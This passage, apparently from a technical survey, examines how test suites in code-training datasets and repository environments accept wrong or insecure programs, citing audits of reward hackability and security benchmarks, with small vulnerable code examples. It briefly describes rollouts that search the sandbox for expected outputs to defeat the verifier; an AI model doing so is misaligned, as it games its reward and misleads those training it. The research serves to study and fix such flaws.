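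A model also writes a validator for these inputs. The expected outputs come from up to eight human solutions per problem. If two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs, the team keeps those inputs and the agreed outputs as tests. For 25.4% of the problems, comparing outputs correctly requires a special function, which GPT-4o also writes. That percentage is close to what Li, Choi and colleagues estimated for CodeContests.

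To test the tests, He and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write programs for 1,253 problems and obtained the true verdicts from official tests or the contest site:

| Tests | Precision | Recall | Precision on the hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0% | 79.0% | 17.8% |
| CodeContests | 51.6% | 86.0% | 10.8% |
| HardTests, only the inputs GPT-4o wrote directly | 42.4% | 92.3% | 8.0% |
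| HardTests, all inputs | 79.2% | 91.7% | 55.9% |

(CodeContests has few AtCoder problems, so the team recreated its method for those.)

On the hardest problems, more than 80% of the programs that TACO's tests accept are wrong, as are 44% of those that HardTests accepts. HardTests loses this advantage on programs written by people, where its precision is 79.1% and TACO's is 81.5%, although TACO still rejects many more correct programs. He et al. attribute the change to slow programs, which large inputs are good at catching. Among incorrect programs, 30.0% of those written by models exceeded the time limit, compared with 14.9% of those written by people. A test suite's accuracy therefore depends on who or what wrote the programs, and rates measured on human submissions may not apply to rollouts.

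HardTests also trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with its own. The model's single-attempt accuracy on 105 LiveCodeBench problems was 38.5% before training, 37.0% after training with TACO's tests and 39.4% after training with HardTests. The share of problems it solved within ten attempts rose from 56.2% to 57.1% with TACO and to 64.8% with HardTests. With only 105 problems, the two trained models differ by two or three problems on a single attempt and by eight within ten attempts, so repeating the experiment could give noticeably different numbers.

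### rStar-Coder: expected outputs by majority

CodeContests+ and HardTests need existing problems with known solutions. *rStar-Coder* uses GPT-4o to write additional problems based on 37,754 existing ones and their solutions. The new problems come without solutions, so they have no trusted program to produce the expected test outputs.

The team uses mutual verification. GPT-4o writes a generator and a validator, which the team uses to produce inputs of sizes from 1 to 100,000. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, writes 16 solutions to each problem, and all of them run on the same 50 or more inputs. If enough solutions give identical outputs on every input, the team accepts those solutions and their outputs. The team reasons that correct programs agree with each other, while incorrect ones usually fail in different ways.

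At least 60% of the 16 solutions must agree, which means 10. For problems based on difficult Codeforces problems, the threshold is 40%, or 7 solutions, which is less than a majority. Of 1,565,632 new problems, 380,560 passed. Adding the old problems brings the dataset to about 418,000.

The team tested the voting method on 64 old problems with known solutions, and it gave the right output for 96.8% of 3,150 inputs. When GPT-4o wrote inputs and outputs directly, 12.7% of the outputs were right. *X-Coder* (2026), which uses a similar vote among solutions from several models, reports 94.7% accuracy on TACO.

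An error rate of 3.2% per output can still make many problems unusable, because with a binary reward a single wrong output makes a correct program score 0. If errors were independent, only about 20% of problems with 50 tests would have no wrong outputs (0.968⁵⁰ ≈ 0.20). The true share is probably much higher, because solutions that share a misunderstanding of a problem will get many of its outputs wrong. The roughly 100 wrong outputs in the experiment could all belong to two or three of the 64 problems, so the share of usable problems can't be calculated from the 96.8% accuracy alone.

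The vote also removes some kinds of test more often than others. *CodeScaler* (2026), which presents reward models for code, points out that difficult or adversarial tests often fail mutual verification and drop out of the dataset. Solutions disagree on these tests, so they would have been the most useful for detecting wrong programs. Problems with several valid answers are also likely to drop out, because correct solutions can print different outputs.

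The team used the dataset for supervised training, so its results don't show how the tests perform as a reward. Training on 580,000 solutions raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model's LiveCodeBench score from 23.3% to 62.5%, but much of this gain may come from imitating QwQ-32B's reasoning. To isolate the effect of the test inputs, the team compared inputs from generator programs with inputs from prompting GPT-4o directly on 150,000 of the new problems, keeping the voting and training the same. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 44.6% with the generators and 42.9% with the prompted inputs.

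### Function-level sets: KodCode and AceCode-87K

Generating tests is simpler when each problem asks for a single function, because a test only has to assert what the function returns for given arguments. KodCode, which *rStar-Coder* describes as 447,000 problems from 12 sources, uses model-written test files for the Python tool pytest. An invented file for the task of finding the largest number might be:

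```
from solution import largest

def test_typical():
    assert largest([4, 9, 6]) == 9

def test_single():
    assert largest([5]) == 5
```

According to *CodeScaler*, KodCode checks its tests by self-verification and requires 100% branch coverage. In self-verification, a model writes both the solution and the tests, and the problem stays in the dataset if the solution passes. 100% branch coverage means that the tests execute every possible path at each decision in the solution.

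Neither condition guarantees good tests. Take the earlier faulty program for this task, rewritten as a function:

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for x in numbers:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The list [4, 9, 6] alone exercises every branch, because the condition is true for 4 and 9 and false for 6. The solution passes both tests with 100% coverage and still gives the wrong result for a list of negative numbers. If the same model writes the solution and the tests, it may overlook negative numbers in both. *CodeScaler* describes *rStar-Coder*'s vote as more robust than KodCode's method.

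Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ACECODER*, built AceCode-87K from about 124,000 Python questions in existing datasets. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question in the style of LeetCode, a site for practising interview problems, and wrote about 20 tests from its understanding of the question. Many of these tests were wrong, so a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, wrote one program per question, and the team deleted every test that this program failed. They then dropped questions with fewer than five remaining tests, which left 87,149 questions with an average of 15.9 tests each.

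For each question, the filter keeps only the tests that one program passes. If that program is wrong, the filter removes correct tests that expose the mistake and keeps incorrect tests that match it. Zeng and colleagues did not compare the tests with verified solutions, so AceCode-87K has no measured true positive or true negative rate.

The tests still produced a useful reward. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for 80 steps with a binary reward on the harder quarter of the questions. The base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, improved from 53.0% to 78.0% on HumanEval+, a benchmark of short Python functions. Its accuracy on LiveCodeBench hardly changed, from 28.7% to 28.5%. The version already trained to follow instructions gained only 0.7 points on average over all benchmarks and lost 1.2 on HumanEval+. Some of the base model's gain may therefore come from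 learning how to answer this kind of question.

### CodeHacker: searching for the errors that tests miss

In some Codeforces rounds, contestants can "hack" another contestant's solution by submitting an input that makes it fail. Shi and colleagues automated this with a language-model agent, which targets programs that pass a dataset's tests but fail the official ones. A hack succeeds if the input obeys the problem's limits, a reference solution handles it correctly, and the target program fails. Any valid list of negative numbers would hack the faulty program that starts its search at 0.

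The agent first repairs the validator and checker by looking for inputs and outputs that they judge wrongly. It then studies the target program by running it on small inputs and calculating, for example, whether an intermediate value would exceed 64 bits. It uses what it learns to write generators for large or unusual inputs. To break programs that compare texts by their hashes, which are numbers computed from the texts, a special module constructs different texts with the same hash. With DeepSeek V3.2 as its language model, the agent broke 64.8% of its targets, compared with 23.8% when the model's reasoning mode was off.

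The "vulnerabilities" in the paper's title are flaws that make a program print a wrong answer, crash, or exceed the time or memory limit on some valid input. The program that ignores negative numbers is vulnerable in this sense. Security flaws alone don't count, so a program that passes its input to `eval` is not vulnerable if it always prints the right answer within those limits.

Shi and colleagues added the successful inputs to CodeContests+ and called the result CodeContests++. They compared it with the older test suites on C++ submissions to 2,000 problems, half of which need a special checker:

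| Tests | Valid inputs | True positive rate, ordinary problems | True negative rate, ordinary problems | True positive rate, special checker | True negative rate, special checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 71.4% | 99.0% | 76.3% | 84.7% | 77.7% |
| TACO | 81.8% | 96.5% | 83.7% | 82.7% | 85.5% |
| HardTests | 97.3% | 98.3% | 79.3% | 86.6% | 75.4% |
| CodeContests+ | 99.7% | 96.0% | 85.7% | 96.6% | 84.0% |
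| CodeContests++ | 100% | 95.9% | 96.3% | 96.4% | 96.1% |

They removed invalid inputs before calculating the error rates and used their repaired checkers for all five suites. The older datasets would have higher error rates as published, which explains why CodeContests does so much better here than in Wang and colleagues' measurements. The true negative rates of CodeContests++ may also be somewhat too high, because its new tests target submissions from the same collection used to measure those rates. A model's rollouts may contain mistakes that don't appear in that collection.

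Qwen3-4B improved more on LiveCodeBench after training with CodeContests++, which has better tests, than with CodeContests+. Its single-attempt accuracy on medium problems was 63.2% before training, 58.8% after training with CodeContests+ and 66.2% with CodeContests++. On hard problems it was 11.8%, 15.1% and 17.1%, and on easy problems the two trained models tied at 94.0%. Over all 287 problems, these percentages correspond to 122, 126 and 134 correct answers. The eight-answer difference between the trained models could partly be luck.

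### Training with leaky tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested the effect of wrongly accepted programs more carefully. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main hypotheses and analysis methods before collecting the data. It uses MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 generated tests per exercise. The original tests are "leaky" because they accept some wrong programs. They accept the same wrong programs every time, so these errors don't average out during training as random errors do.

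Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 exercises for 400 steps, using eight rollouts per group. One version got its rewards from the original tests and the other from the additional tests only. Everything else was the same, and Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds. Zhang then scored both versions on 292 other exercises, using the additional tests.

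The version trained with the stronger tests was ahead by 0.20 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Before the experiment, Zhang had set 1.5 points as the largest difference that would count as harmless. The upper bound was well below this limit, and the upper bounds for two other small models were also below it.

Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that were rewarded for passing the leaky original tests but failed the additional ones, and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. The rest failed for reasons such as time limits or mistakes in the additional tests. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one rollout passed the original tests, every rollout that passed them failed the additional tests, so only programs that failed the additional tests received positive advantage.

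However, the share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow during training. The models already made the same characteristic mistakes before training, and the leaky tests did not discourage them. When a group also contained a correct program, GRPO gave correct and wrong programs the same advantage, so it did not favor the wrong ones.

The difference was 0.20 points, so under these conditions the leak did little measurable damage to the model's average ability, though the damage may not have been zero. Zhang notes that the experiment can't reliably detect differences between about 0.2 and 1.5 points. Training improved the models by only about 2 points, so a loss of 0.75 points, which the experiment could miss, would be more than a third of the benefit. Larger models, longer training and harder problems could also give a different result. On hard contest problems, correct rollouts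 are rarer and wrong programs can receive most of the rewards. The contest datasets that He, Wang and their colleagues replaced also rejected many correct programs, an error that Zhang's experiment was not designed to study.

Someone choosing a dataset can check before training whether its tests accept wrong programs. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many of those that passed the original tests failed the additional ones. This count predicted well in which exercises wrong programs would earn reward during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests of the 18 worst exercises would have removed about half of the wrongly rewarded programs.

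Better tests measure correctness more accurately, but not other properties of a program. Even a perfect suite could not distinguish the `int` and `eval` programs described earlier. The `eval` program does harm only if an attacker sends Python code where the problem specifies a number, and validators reject such inputs because they break the problem's rules.

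## What repository environments check

In a repository environment, the model changes existing software instead of writing a small program from scratch. That software may handle logins, uploaded files or network requests, so a careless change can create a security weakness. Whether the weakness lowers the model's reward depends mostly on tests that the project's developers wrote for their own purposes.

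### How a repository task works

Most tasks come from open-source projects on GitHub. An issue there reports a bug or requests a feature, and a pull request proposes a code change, which the project's maintainers review and may merge. When a merged pull request resolves an issue, a dataset builder can use the issue as the problem description and the pull request as a working solution. SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, made this method standard for evaluating models. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted it for training.

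Each task has five parts:

- a snapshot of the repository from before the change
- the issue text, which serves as the prompt
- a container that holds the snapshot and every library it needs
- the reference change, meaning the code that the developers merged, which the model should not see
- the project's tests, including any that the developers added or edited along with the change

In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) explain how the last two parts produce a reward. They split each pull request into a test patch, which contains the changes to test files, and a solution patch, which contains all other changes. They run all the project's tests on the snapshot twice, first with only the test patch applied and then with both patches.

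Fail-to-pass tests fail before the reference change and pass after it, so they check the behaviour that the change introduced. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after, and check that a solution doesn't break existing behaviour. Tests that fail after the change can't be used to judge a solution, because the developers' solution fails them too.

During a rollout, the model reads files, runs commands and edits code over many turns. The successful attempts that Pan's team collected averaged about 19 turns. When the model finishes, the verifier runs the tests on the edited code. The reward is usually binary, and the model receives it only if all the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass.

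For example, suppose a project contains this invented function:

```
def read_report(name):
    name = os.path.basename(name)      # removes any folder names
    with open(os.path.join("reports", name)) as f:
        return f.read()
```

An issue asks for `read_report("may")` to work as well as `read_report("may.txt")`. The developers' change adds ".txt" to names that lack it, and comes with one new test. The two runs give these results:

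| Test | Before the reference change | After it | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_report("may")` returns the May report | Fails | Passes | Fail-to-pass |
| `read_report("may.txt")` returns the May report | Passes | Passes | Pass-to-pass |
| An unknown name raises an error | Passes | Passes | Pass-to-pass |
| Reports upload to a backup server | Fails | Fails | None, because the container has no network access |

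One rollout adds ".txt" only where it is missing. It passes the first three tests and gets a reward of 1. Another always adds ".txt", so it looks for "may.txt.txt", fails the second test and gets 0. A third rewrites the function like this:

```
def read_report(name):
    if not name.endswith(".txt"):
        name += ".txt"
    return open("reports/" + name).read()
```

This version also passes the three tests and gets a reward of 1, but it drops the line that removes folder names. A call to `read_report("../private/salaries")` now returns a file from outside the reports folder. This weakness is called path traversal (CWE-22), and anyone could exploit it if the names came from web requests. GRPO would give this rollout the same advantage as the first one.

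One more pass-to-pass test could have prevented this. It would put a file in the private folder, request it through `read_report`, and check for an error. The original function and the reference change both pass such a test, and the third rollout fails it. Repository tests can therefore check security if someone has written the right ones.

However, the tests can't check for more security than the reference change provides, because every test that counts must pass with that change in place. If the developers' solution has a weakness, a test that exposes it fails in the second run and is excluded, so a rollout with the same weakness loses no reward.

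### Four sources of tasks and tests

SWE-Gym contains 2,438 tasks from 11 Python repositories. Its issues, solutions and tests all come from the projects' developers. An average task has about 761 tests, of which only 10 are fail-to-pass, and its reference change edits about 70 lines. Pan and colleagues extracted 64,689 candidate tasks from 358 repositories but built containers for only the 11, which took around 200 hours of manual work. Nearly a third of the finished tasks come from pandas, a data-analysis library.

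Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, avoided most of this work by reversing the order. They first set up a container for the current version of a repository and then put bugs into it. Removing the bug is the reference change. This gave them 50,137 tasks from 128 Python repositories for about $1,360 and 20 hours of human labour. They made the bugs in five ways:

| How the bug arises | Tasks | Candidates that broke a test |
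|---|---|---|
| A language model adds a bug to a function | 17,887 | 56.0% |
| A script alters the code at random, for example by removing a condition | 15,641 | 40.2% |
| A script combines several bugs from the same file or module | 10,092 | 96.9% |
| A language model rewrites a function from its header and description | 4,173 | 35.0% |
| A language model undoes an old pull request | 2,344 | 33.8% |

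The fail-to-pass tests are existing tests that the bug breaks. A language model generates the issue text from the bug, the code of one of these tests and the output of the test run.

Yang's team discarded every candidate that broke no test. Some of those candidates were probably harmless, but others changed code that the tests don't cover. If a random edit removes a permission check and all the tests still pass, it never becomes a task. SWE-smith can therefore reward a model for restoring a security check only where the project already tests for it. The newer *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) creates bugs differently, by training a model on real bug fixes in reverse so that it learns to add varied bugs to new code.

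Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) built the tasks in *R2E-Gym* from commits, the individual changes in a project's history. This gave them more material, because many commits have no issue or pull request attached. They produced 8,135 tasks and trained on 4,578 of them, leaving out repositories that SWE-bench also uses. They used a commit's own tests when these were suitable and otherwise generated fail-to-pass tests.

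A language model then writes the problem statement from the code change and the fail-to-pass tests. Training on these generated statements seems to work as well as training on real issues. Models trained on 400 examples with generated statements solved 27.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench, compared with 28.0% for models trained on 400 examples with real ones. Generating the statement this way also ties it closely to the tests, and a security requirement that the commit doesn't touch is unlikely to appear in the statement or the tests.

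SWE-rebench V2 uses real issues and covers 20 programming languages. Badertdinov and colleagues began with 29.5 million pull requests. Of these, 8.6 million included tests, and 805,598 of those were also linked to an issue. Filtering by repository left 583,809. An agent then tried to install each project and run its tests. It succeeded for about a fifth of the repositories, and 41,349 tasks had at least one fail-to-pass test. The researchers used three language models to remove tasks with unclear issues, and three repeat runs to remove those with unstable test results. The final dataset has 32,079 tasks from 3,617 repositories.

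The same team also released more than 120,000 tasks based on pull requests without a linked issue. A model wrote the problem statements for these tasks, and in a sample of 509 statements, 23% revealed some detail of the solution.

Every project in the main dataset has to run in a single container. This excludes many systems that need several services or an external database, including some where untrusted data passes from a web server to a database.

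| Dataset | Source of the task | Source of the tests | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Real issues and pull requests | The project's developers | The new behaviour that the developers tested works, and their other tests still pass |
| SWE-smith | Artificial bugs, with issue text by a model | Existing project tests | The code again does what the broken tests require |
| R2E-Gym | Commits, with problem statements by a model | The commit's own tests, or generated ones | The code matches the commit on the tested cases |
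| SWE-rebench V2 | Real issues and pull requests in 20 languages | The project's developers | As for SWE-Gym, with test results that stayed the same in three repeat runs |

Some tasks also reject correct work. Badertdinov's team ran seven models on 300 tasks and found tests that call a function by a name the issue never mentions, so a model can solve the problem as described and still fail. The team now labels tasks with such problems and supplies the names and signatures the tests use. Given three attempts at each of 60 tasks, GLM 4.7 solved 34% of those without a warning label but only 6% of those with one. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark of 202 tasks in 13 less common languages. It builds on SWE-rebench V2 and repairs faulty descriptions and tests so that difficult tasks can stay in the set.

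In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 147 environments, including SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-rebench V2. They found problems with nearly all the open ones, such as incomplete specifications, empty problem statements and missing reference solutions. During the run, they merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories, including some for environments they had built themselves. They warn that when a broken environment wrongly returns zero reward, the trainer treats it as a real failure. These false zeros tend to occur after particular kinds of behaviour, so they bias what the model learns.

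### Final states and scores without tests

Terminal environments give the model a command line and a job, such as configuring a server or processing files. There may be no code for the tests to call, so they inspect the state of the container after the model has finished. SETA-Env, from Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SETA*, has 4,567 of these environments, and 35.8% of them involve system administration. A model wrote the instructions, container, solution and tests for each, drawing on sources such as question-and-answer sites. The reward is the share of tests passed, plus 0.2 if all of them pass, for a maximum of 1.2. Shen and colleagues require every test to fail if the model does nothing and to pass after the stored solution has run. They also remove tests for anything not in the instructions. These rules make the rewards fairer, but they leave little room for unstated security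 requirements. For example, a password file might be private at the start and need to stay private. A test for that alone would pass before the model did anything, so the first rule excludes it. If the instructions don't mention the file's permissions, the second rule excludes it too. A model that makes the file readable by every user to get a program working could then earn the full reward.

Another approach replaces or supplements the tests with a model that reads the rollout. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model to answer "yes" or "no" to whether an attempt resolved the issue. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so it falls between 0 and 1. The paper's hybrid reward adds 1 to this score if the tests pass and subtracts 0.5 if the attempt is unfinished. A model trained with the hybrid reward solved 54.8% of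 SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained with tests alone. Unlike the tests, this reward can differ between two rollouts that both pass, such as the safe and unsafe versions of `read_report`. But Shum and colleagues used fail-to-pass tests to label the scoring model's training examples as good or bad. An unsafe attempt that passed those tests would have counted as good, so the training did not specifically teach the model to prefer the safe version. Jain and colleagues also found that style and the agent's written reasoning can sway scoring models of this kind.

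### How often wrong fixes pass

A project's tests cover only some of the ways a fix can be wrong. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how many wrong fixes passed the tests in data that researchers had already used for training.

The first dataset came from SWE-smith. Yang and colleagues had a strong model attempt their tasks, kept the attempts that passed the tests, and trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate 5,016 of them. This is supervised training, but the tests worked like a binary reward because the model learned only from attempts that passed.

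Rajan compared the code changes in these attempts with the reference fixes. Of the 3,973 changes that could be extracted, 280 matched the reference and 3,693 differed from it. A different change may still be correct, so Rajan tested one per task in 12 repositories:

1. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a script that called the changed code with 6 to 12 inputs, and marked which inputs the issue described.
2. The script ran twice on the reference fix. Rajan dropped any input that gave different results in the two runs.
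3. The script then ran on the change from the training data, and Rajan compared the results with the reference.
4. Where they differed on an input that the issue described, Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether the change was wrong, harmless or unclear.

Rajan then repeated the process with the training data for R2E-Gym's 32-billion-parameter model, using five repositories.

| | SWE-smith | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
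| Attempts in the training data | 5,016 | 3,231 |
| Changes with a usable result | 873 | 485 |
| Different from the reference on a case in the issue | 169 (19.4%) | 81 (16.7%) |
| Different only on other cases | 41% | 59% |
| Judged to be wrong fixes | 60 (6.9%) | 26 (5.4%) |

The 19.4% is an upper limit for the errors that these scripts found on cases in the issue. The reviewing model judged 91 of the 169 changes harmless and 18 unclear. Some of the harmless changes, for example, returned results in a different order. In 15 of the harmless cases, the change followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did. That can happen in SWE-smith because a model wrote the issue text after the bug existed.

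The share of wrong fixes is less certain than the share of differences. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the same 169 cases without seeing the first verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 wrong fixes and added 32 others, so the share ranges from 6.4% to 10.5%. All the reviewers were models from the same family as the model that wrote the scripts. The 12 repositories were not a random sample of the 123 in the data. A script with a dozen inputs can also easily miss an error.

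A third check covered a broader sample of 384 rewarded rollouts on SWE-rebench V2 tasks from 229 repositories, and Rajan counted nine wrong fixes, or 2.3%. The review was stricter this time, so the figure is a lower limit and doesn't show that SWE-rebench V2 has better tests.

Two of the wrong fixes affected security. In SWE-smith's data, one change removed two checks from an OAuth token endpoint, which issues credentials that let one application use an account on another without knowing its password. The first check refused requests sent without HTTPS, which anyone on the network could read, and the second refused requests signed with a method that the server doesn't allow. The tests used to select this change did not catch either removal.

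The other case, from R2E-Gym's data, involved the `wild_domain` setting. When it is false, a website should not share its cookie with all of its subdomains, but the accepted change shared it anyway. If the cookie identifies a logged-in user, whoever controls one subdomain may be able to take over that user's session.

Tests could have caught most of these errors. For 55 of the 60 wrong fixes in SWE-smith's data, Rajan's system wrote a test that passes on the reference fix and fails on the accepted change.

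The audit was not designed to count security weaknesses and would miss many of them. The reviewers looked only at differences on inputs that the issue described. In the `read_report` example, the issue is about file extensions and doesn't mention other folders, so nobody would have reviewed the unsafe version's behavior on paths to other folders. A weakness that the reference fix shares would not show up as a difference.

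### Working code that is insecure

Finding these weaknesses takes tests written specifically for security. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark that includes such tests. It contains 186 feature requests for real Python projects and covers 79 CWE types.

Each task starts from a commit in which developers fixed a vulnerability and changed the tests. Zhao's team went back to the version before the fix and had an agent remove the whole vulnerable feature. Another agent wrote a request for that feature without mentioning security. The team used the tests from before the fix as functional tests and the tests added with the fix as security tests. It checked every security test by hand and revised those that only one particular implementation could pass.

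A task had to meet three conditions:

| Version of the code | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature removed | Fail | Fail |
| Original, vulnerable feature | Pass | Fail |
| Feature after the developers' fix | Pass | Pass |

The middle row means that every task includes a vulnerable, human-written implementation that passes the functional tests. A reward based only on those tests would give that implementation full credit. On average, a task has 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests.

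The best agent in the study used Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model. It produced working code for 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure, so 79.3% of its working solutions were vulnerable. At these rates, a reward that checks only whether the code works would be given to 570 of 1,000 training rollouts, and about 452 of those would be vulnerable.

Ordinary feature requests would probably give a lower figure, because Zhao and colleagues chose features that a human developer had already got wrong. Newer models may also do better. Still, the study shows that functional tests from real projects can accept a lot of insecure code. Telling the agent to look for security risks, or naming the relevant CWE types, made its code more secure but reduced the share of working solutions by about 7 percentage points.

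*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models and examined the effect of the surrounding code. One experiment used 20 pairs of tasks from five C and C++ projects. In each task, the agent had to fill in missing code where the original once had a memory-safety flaw, such as failing to check the length of some data. The two tasks in a pair differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure.

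All five models wrote less secure code when the similar code was insecure. The share of attempts that built successfully and avoided the known flaw fell by 25 to 49 percentage points, averaging 35.4. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91.0% to 42.0%. The only functional requirement was that the project built, so some of these attempts might have failed the project's own tests.

The other experiment did include functional tests. Agents wrote 96 web applications in folders next to unrelated applications. Compared with no neighbours, insecure neighbours lowered the share of applications that both worked and were secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4. The effect was much smaller here, perhaps because the agents didn't need the neighbouring code to do their task.

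When Sun and colleagues asked the models to review their own vulnerable code, the models identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked to explain the code instead, they answered in 76.5% of cases that they had followed a similar piece of code. The study did not train any models, but it suggests a problem for training on real repositories. If a rollout copies an insecure pattern from the project and the tests pass, the reward reinforces the copying.

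Repository tasks thus contain many security requirements that their tests mostly don't check, such as keeping a file private or refusing an unencrypted request. The main exception is tasks whose issue is about security. SWE-rebench V2 has a category for these, and their fail-to-pass tests can check that the reported weakness is gone. In the other categories, a security requirement affects the reward only if an existing test happens to cover it. Badertdinov's team plans to extend the reward beyond correctness and names performance, latency and memory use as candidates, but not security.

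## Why a program that reads and prints text has almost no attack surface

The unsafe version of `read_report` is dangerous if strangers can choose the file name and the server holds files they shouldn't see. A contest solution reads text that the problem setter wrote and prints an answer for the judge to check. Its code may be just as careless, but usually nobody can exploit it.

A contest solution has almost no attack surface. The glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, defines an attack surface as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data.

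### Measuring an attack surface

Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, turned this idea into a measurement. They describe a program's environment as a user, who represents the attacker, a store of data, and all other systems. The program's attack surface then has three parts:

- entry and exit points, which are the functions that receive data from the environment or send data to it
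- channels, such as network sockets, through which an attacker can connect
- untrusted data items, such as files, cookies and database records, which persist between runs and which the attacker can also reach

Each item's weight is the damage an attacker could do with it divided by the effort of gaining access to it. A function that runs with administrator rights therefore has a higher weight than one with ordinary rights. Adding up the weights gives one number for each part. Manadhata and colleagues used the method to compare two mail servers and two file-transfer servers. *An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) is a journal version.

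A larger attack surface means that an attacker can probably exploit a program's existing flaws with less effort and do more damage. It does not measure code quality, since a program may have few or many flaws whatever the size of its attack surface.

Here is a typical contest solution next to a web application that uses `read_report`:

| | Contest solution | Web application |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and exit points | The code that reads the input and prints the answer | Functions that handle requests, read files or write responses and logs |
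| Channels | Standard input and standard output | Network sockets, often including a database connection |
| Untrusted data items | None | Uploaded files, cookies, database records |
| Who supplies the data | The problem setter | Anyone who can reach the server |
| What an attacker could gain | Nothing of value | Other users' reports, passwords, control of the server |

Contest rules limit what a program can read and write. ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025), the rules of the main university contest, require programs to read all input from standard input and write all output to standard output. The judge also starts a new copy of the program for each test, so one test can't leave data behind for the next. The team manual of DOMjudge (2024), a contest judging system, lists reading or writing files among the possible causes of a run error. When Wang and colleagues built CodeContests+, they removed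 the few problems that required file input or output.

All three parts of NIST's definition therefore cover little in such a program. An attacker could enter only by controlling the input text. The effect would normally be a wrong answer, a crash or a delay in a process that ends after one test. The output would reveal only what the program calculated from the attacker's own input, because the program has no secrets and no other users.

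A program's attack surface depends on its environment, so it can grow without any change to the code. If someone puts the same solution behind a public web form, strangers can choose its input. A dataset's reward, however, measures how the program performs in the setting the problem describes.

### The program as attacker

Contest organisers' security concerns are mostly about protecting the judging system from submitted programs, rather than about attacks on the programs themselves. Mareš (2021) points out in *Security of Grading Systems* that graders have to run potentially malicious code. In *Security of Programming Contest Systems*, Forišek also treats the submitted program as the possible attacker, recommends designing a contest system as a secure IT system, and analyses threats specific to contests.

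The rules of the International Olympiad in Informatics, IOI (2025), treat tampering with the grading system as cheating by the contestant. They also forbid solutions from accessing files or standard input directly, so solutions exchange data with the grader only through functions the task specifies.

In training, a rollout that searches the sandbox for the expected outputs is attacking the verifier. The remedy is better isolation, with those outputs stored where the program can't read them. A security reward is meant to prevent a different problem, which is code that someone could attack if it ran in another setting, such as a program that calls `eval` on its input.

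### Guaranteed input

Contestants can assume that their programs will receive valid input, whereas secure programming requires treating input as potentially hostile. ICPC's rules guarantee that every test follows the format and limits in the problem statement. Kattis' *How do I handle input that does not follow the input specification?* (2021), a help page from one of the sites APPS draws problems from, states that contestants don't need to validate their input. Codeforces makes problem setters responsible for checking input by requiring them to supply a validator.

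Suppose the task of finding the largest number promises that n is at most 100,000. This C++ program is then correct:

```
#include <algorithm>
#include <iostream>

int a[100000];

int main() {
    int n;
    std::cin >> n;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) std::cin >> a[i];
    std::cout << *std::max_element(a, a + n) << "\n";
}
```

The array has exactly enough room for the largest legal input. If n were 100,001, the program would write the last number just past the end of the array, which is an out-of-bounds write (CWE-787). Someone who could choose n and the numbers could overwrite neighbouring memory with chosen values, which in some programs is enough to take control. In a network server, the same loop would be a serious vulnerability.

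No test in the dataset can expose this, because a validator would reject any input with n above 100,000. Such an input also has no expected output, since the problem statement doesn't specify what the program should do with it. A second version that checks n before filling the array would print the same answers on all legal inputs and get the same functional reward.

A developer could have written a test for the unsafe file names in the repository example, but a test with n = 100,001 would contradict the contest problem's limit on n. A dataset builder could change the problem statement to require the word "INVALID" for oversized inputs, but checking for it would then be an ordinary functional test.

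Some guarantees go beyond size limits. The Codeforces post *Please Stop Guaranteeing Things* distinguishes two meanings of "it is guaranteed". Either the promised fact follows from the other limits, or the guarantee excludes inputs that would otherwise be legal. One of the post's examples gives two integers A and B from 1 to 100 and asks for an integer C that makes (A − C) × (B − C) negative, with a guarantee that C exists. C must lie strictly between A and B, so the guarantee rules out equal and neighbouring values. A program that tries larger and larger values of C until one works is therefore a correct solution, even though it would run forever on A = B = 5.

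A reviewer who saw only these programs might reasonably report a missing bounds check and a possible endless loop. Whether those reports are right depends on what the problem statement guarantees about the input, and a tool that analyzes only the code does not have that information.

### Sources, sinks and assets

Many vulnerabilities have a source, where data from an attacker enters the program, and a sink, an operation that does harm when it receives hostile data. In `read_report`, the source is the name in a web request and the sink is the call that opens a file. Other weaknesses, such as missing authorisation, depend on the program having something to protect, like a private record.

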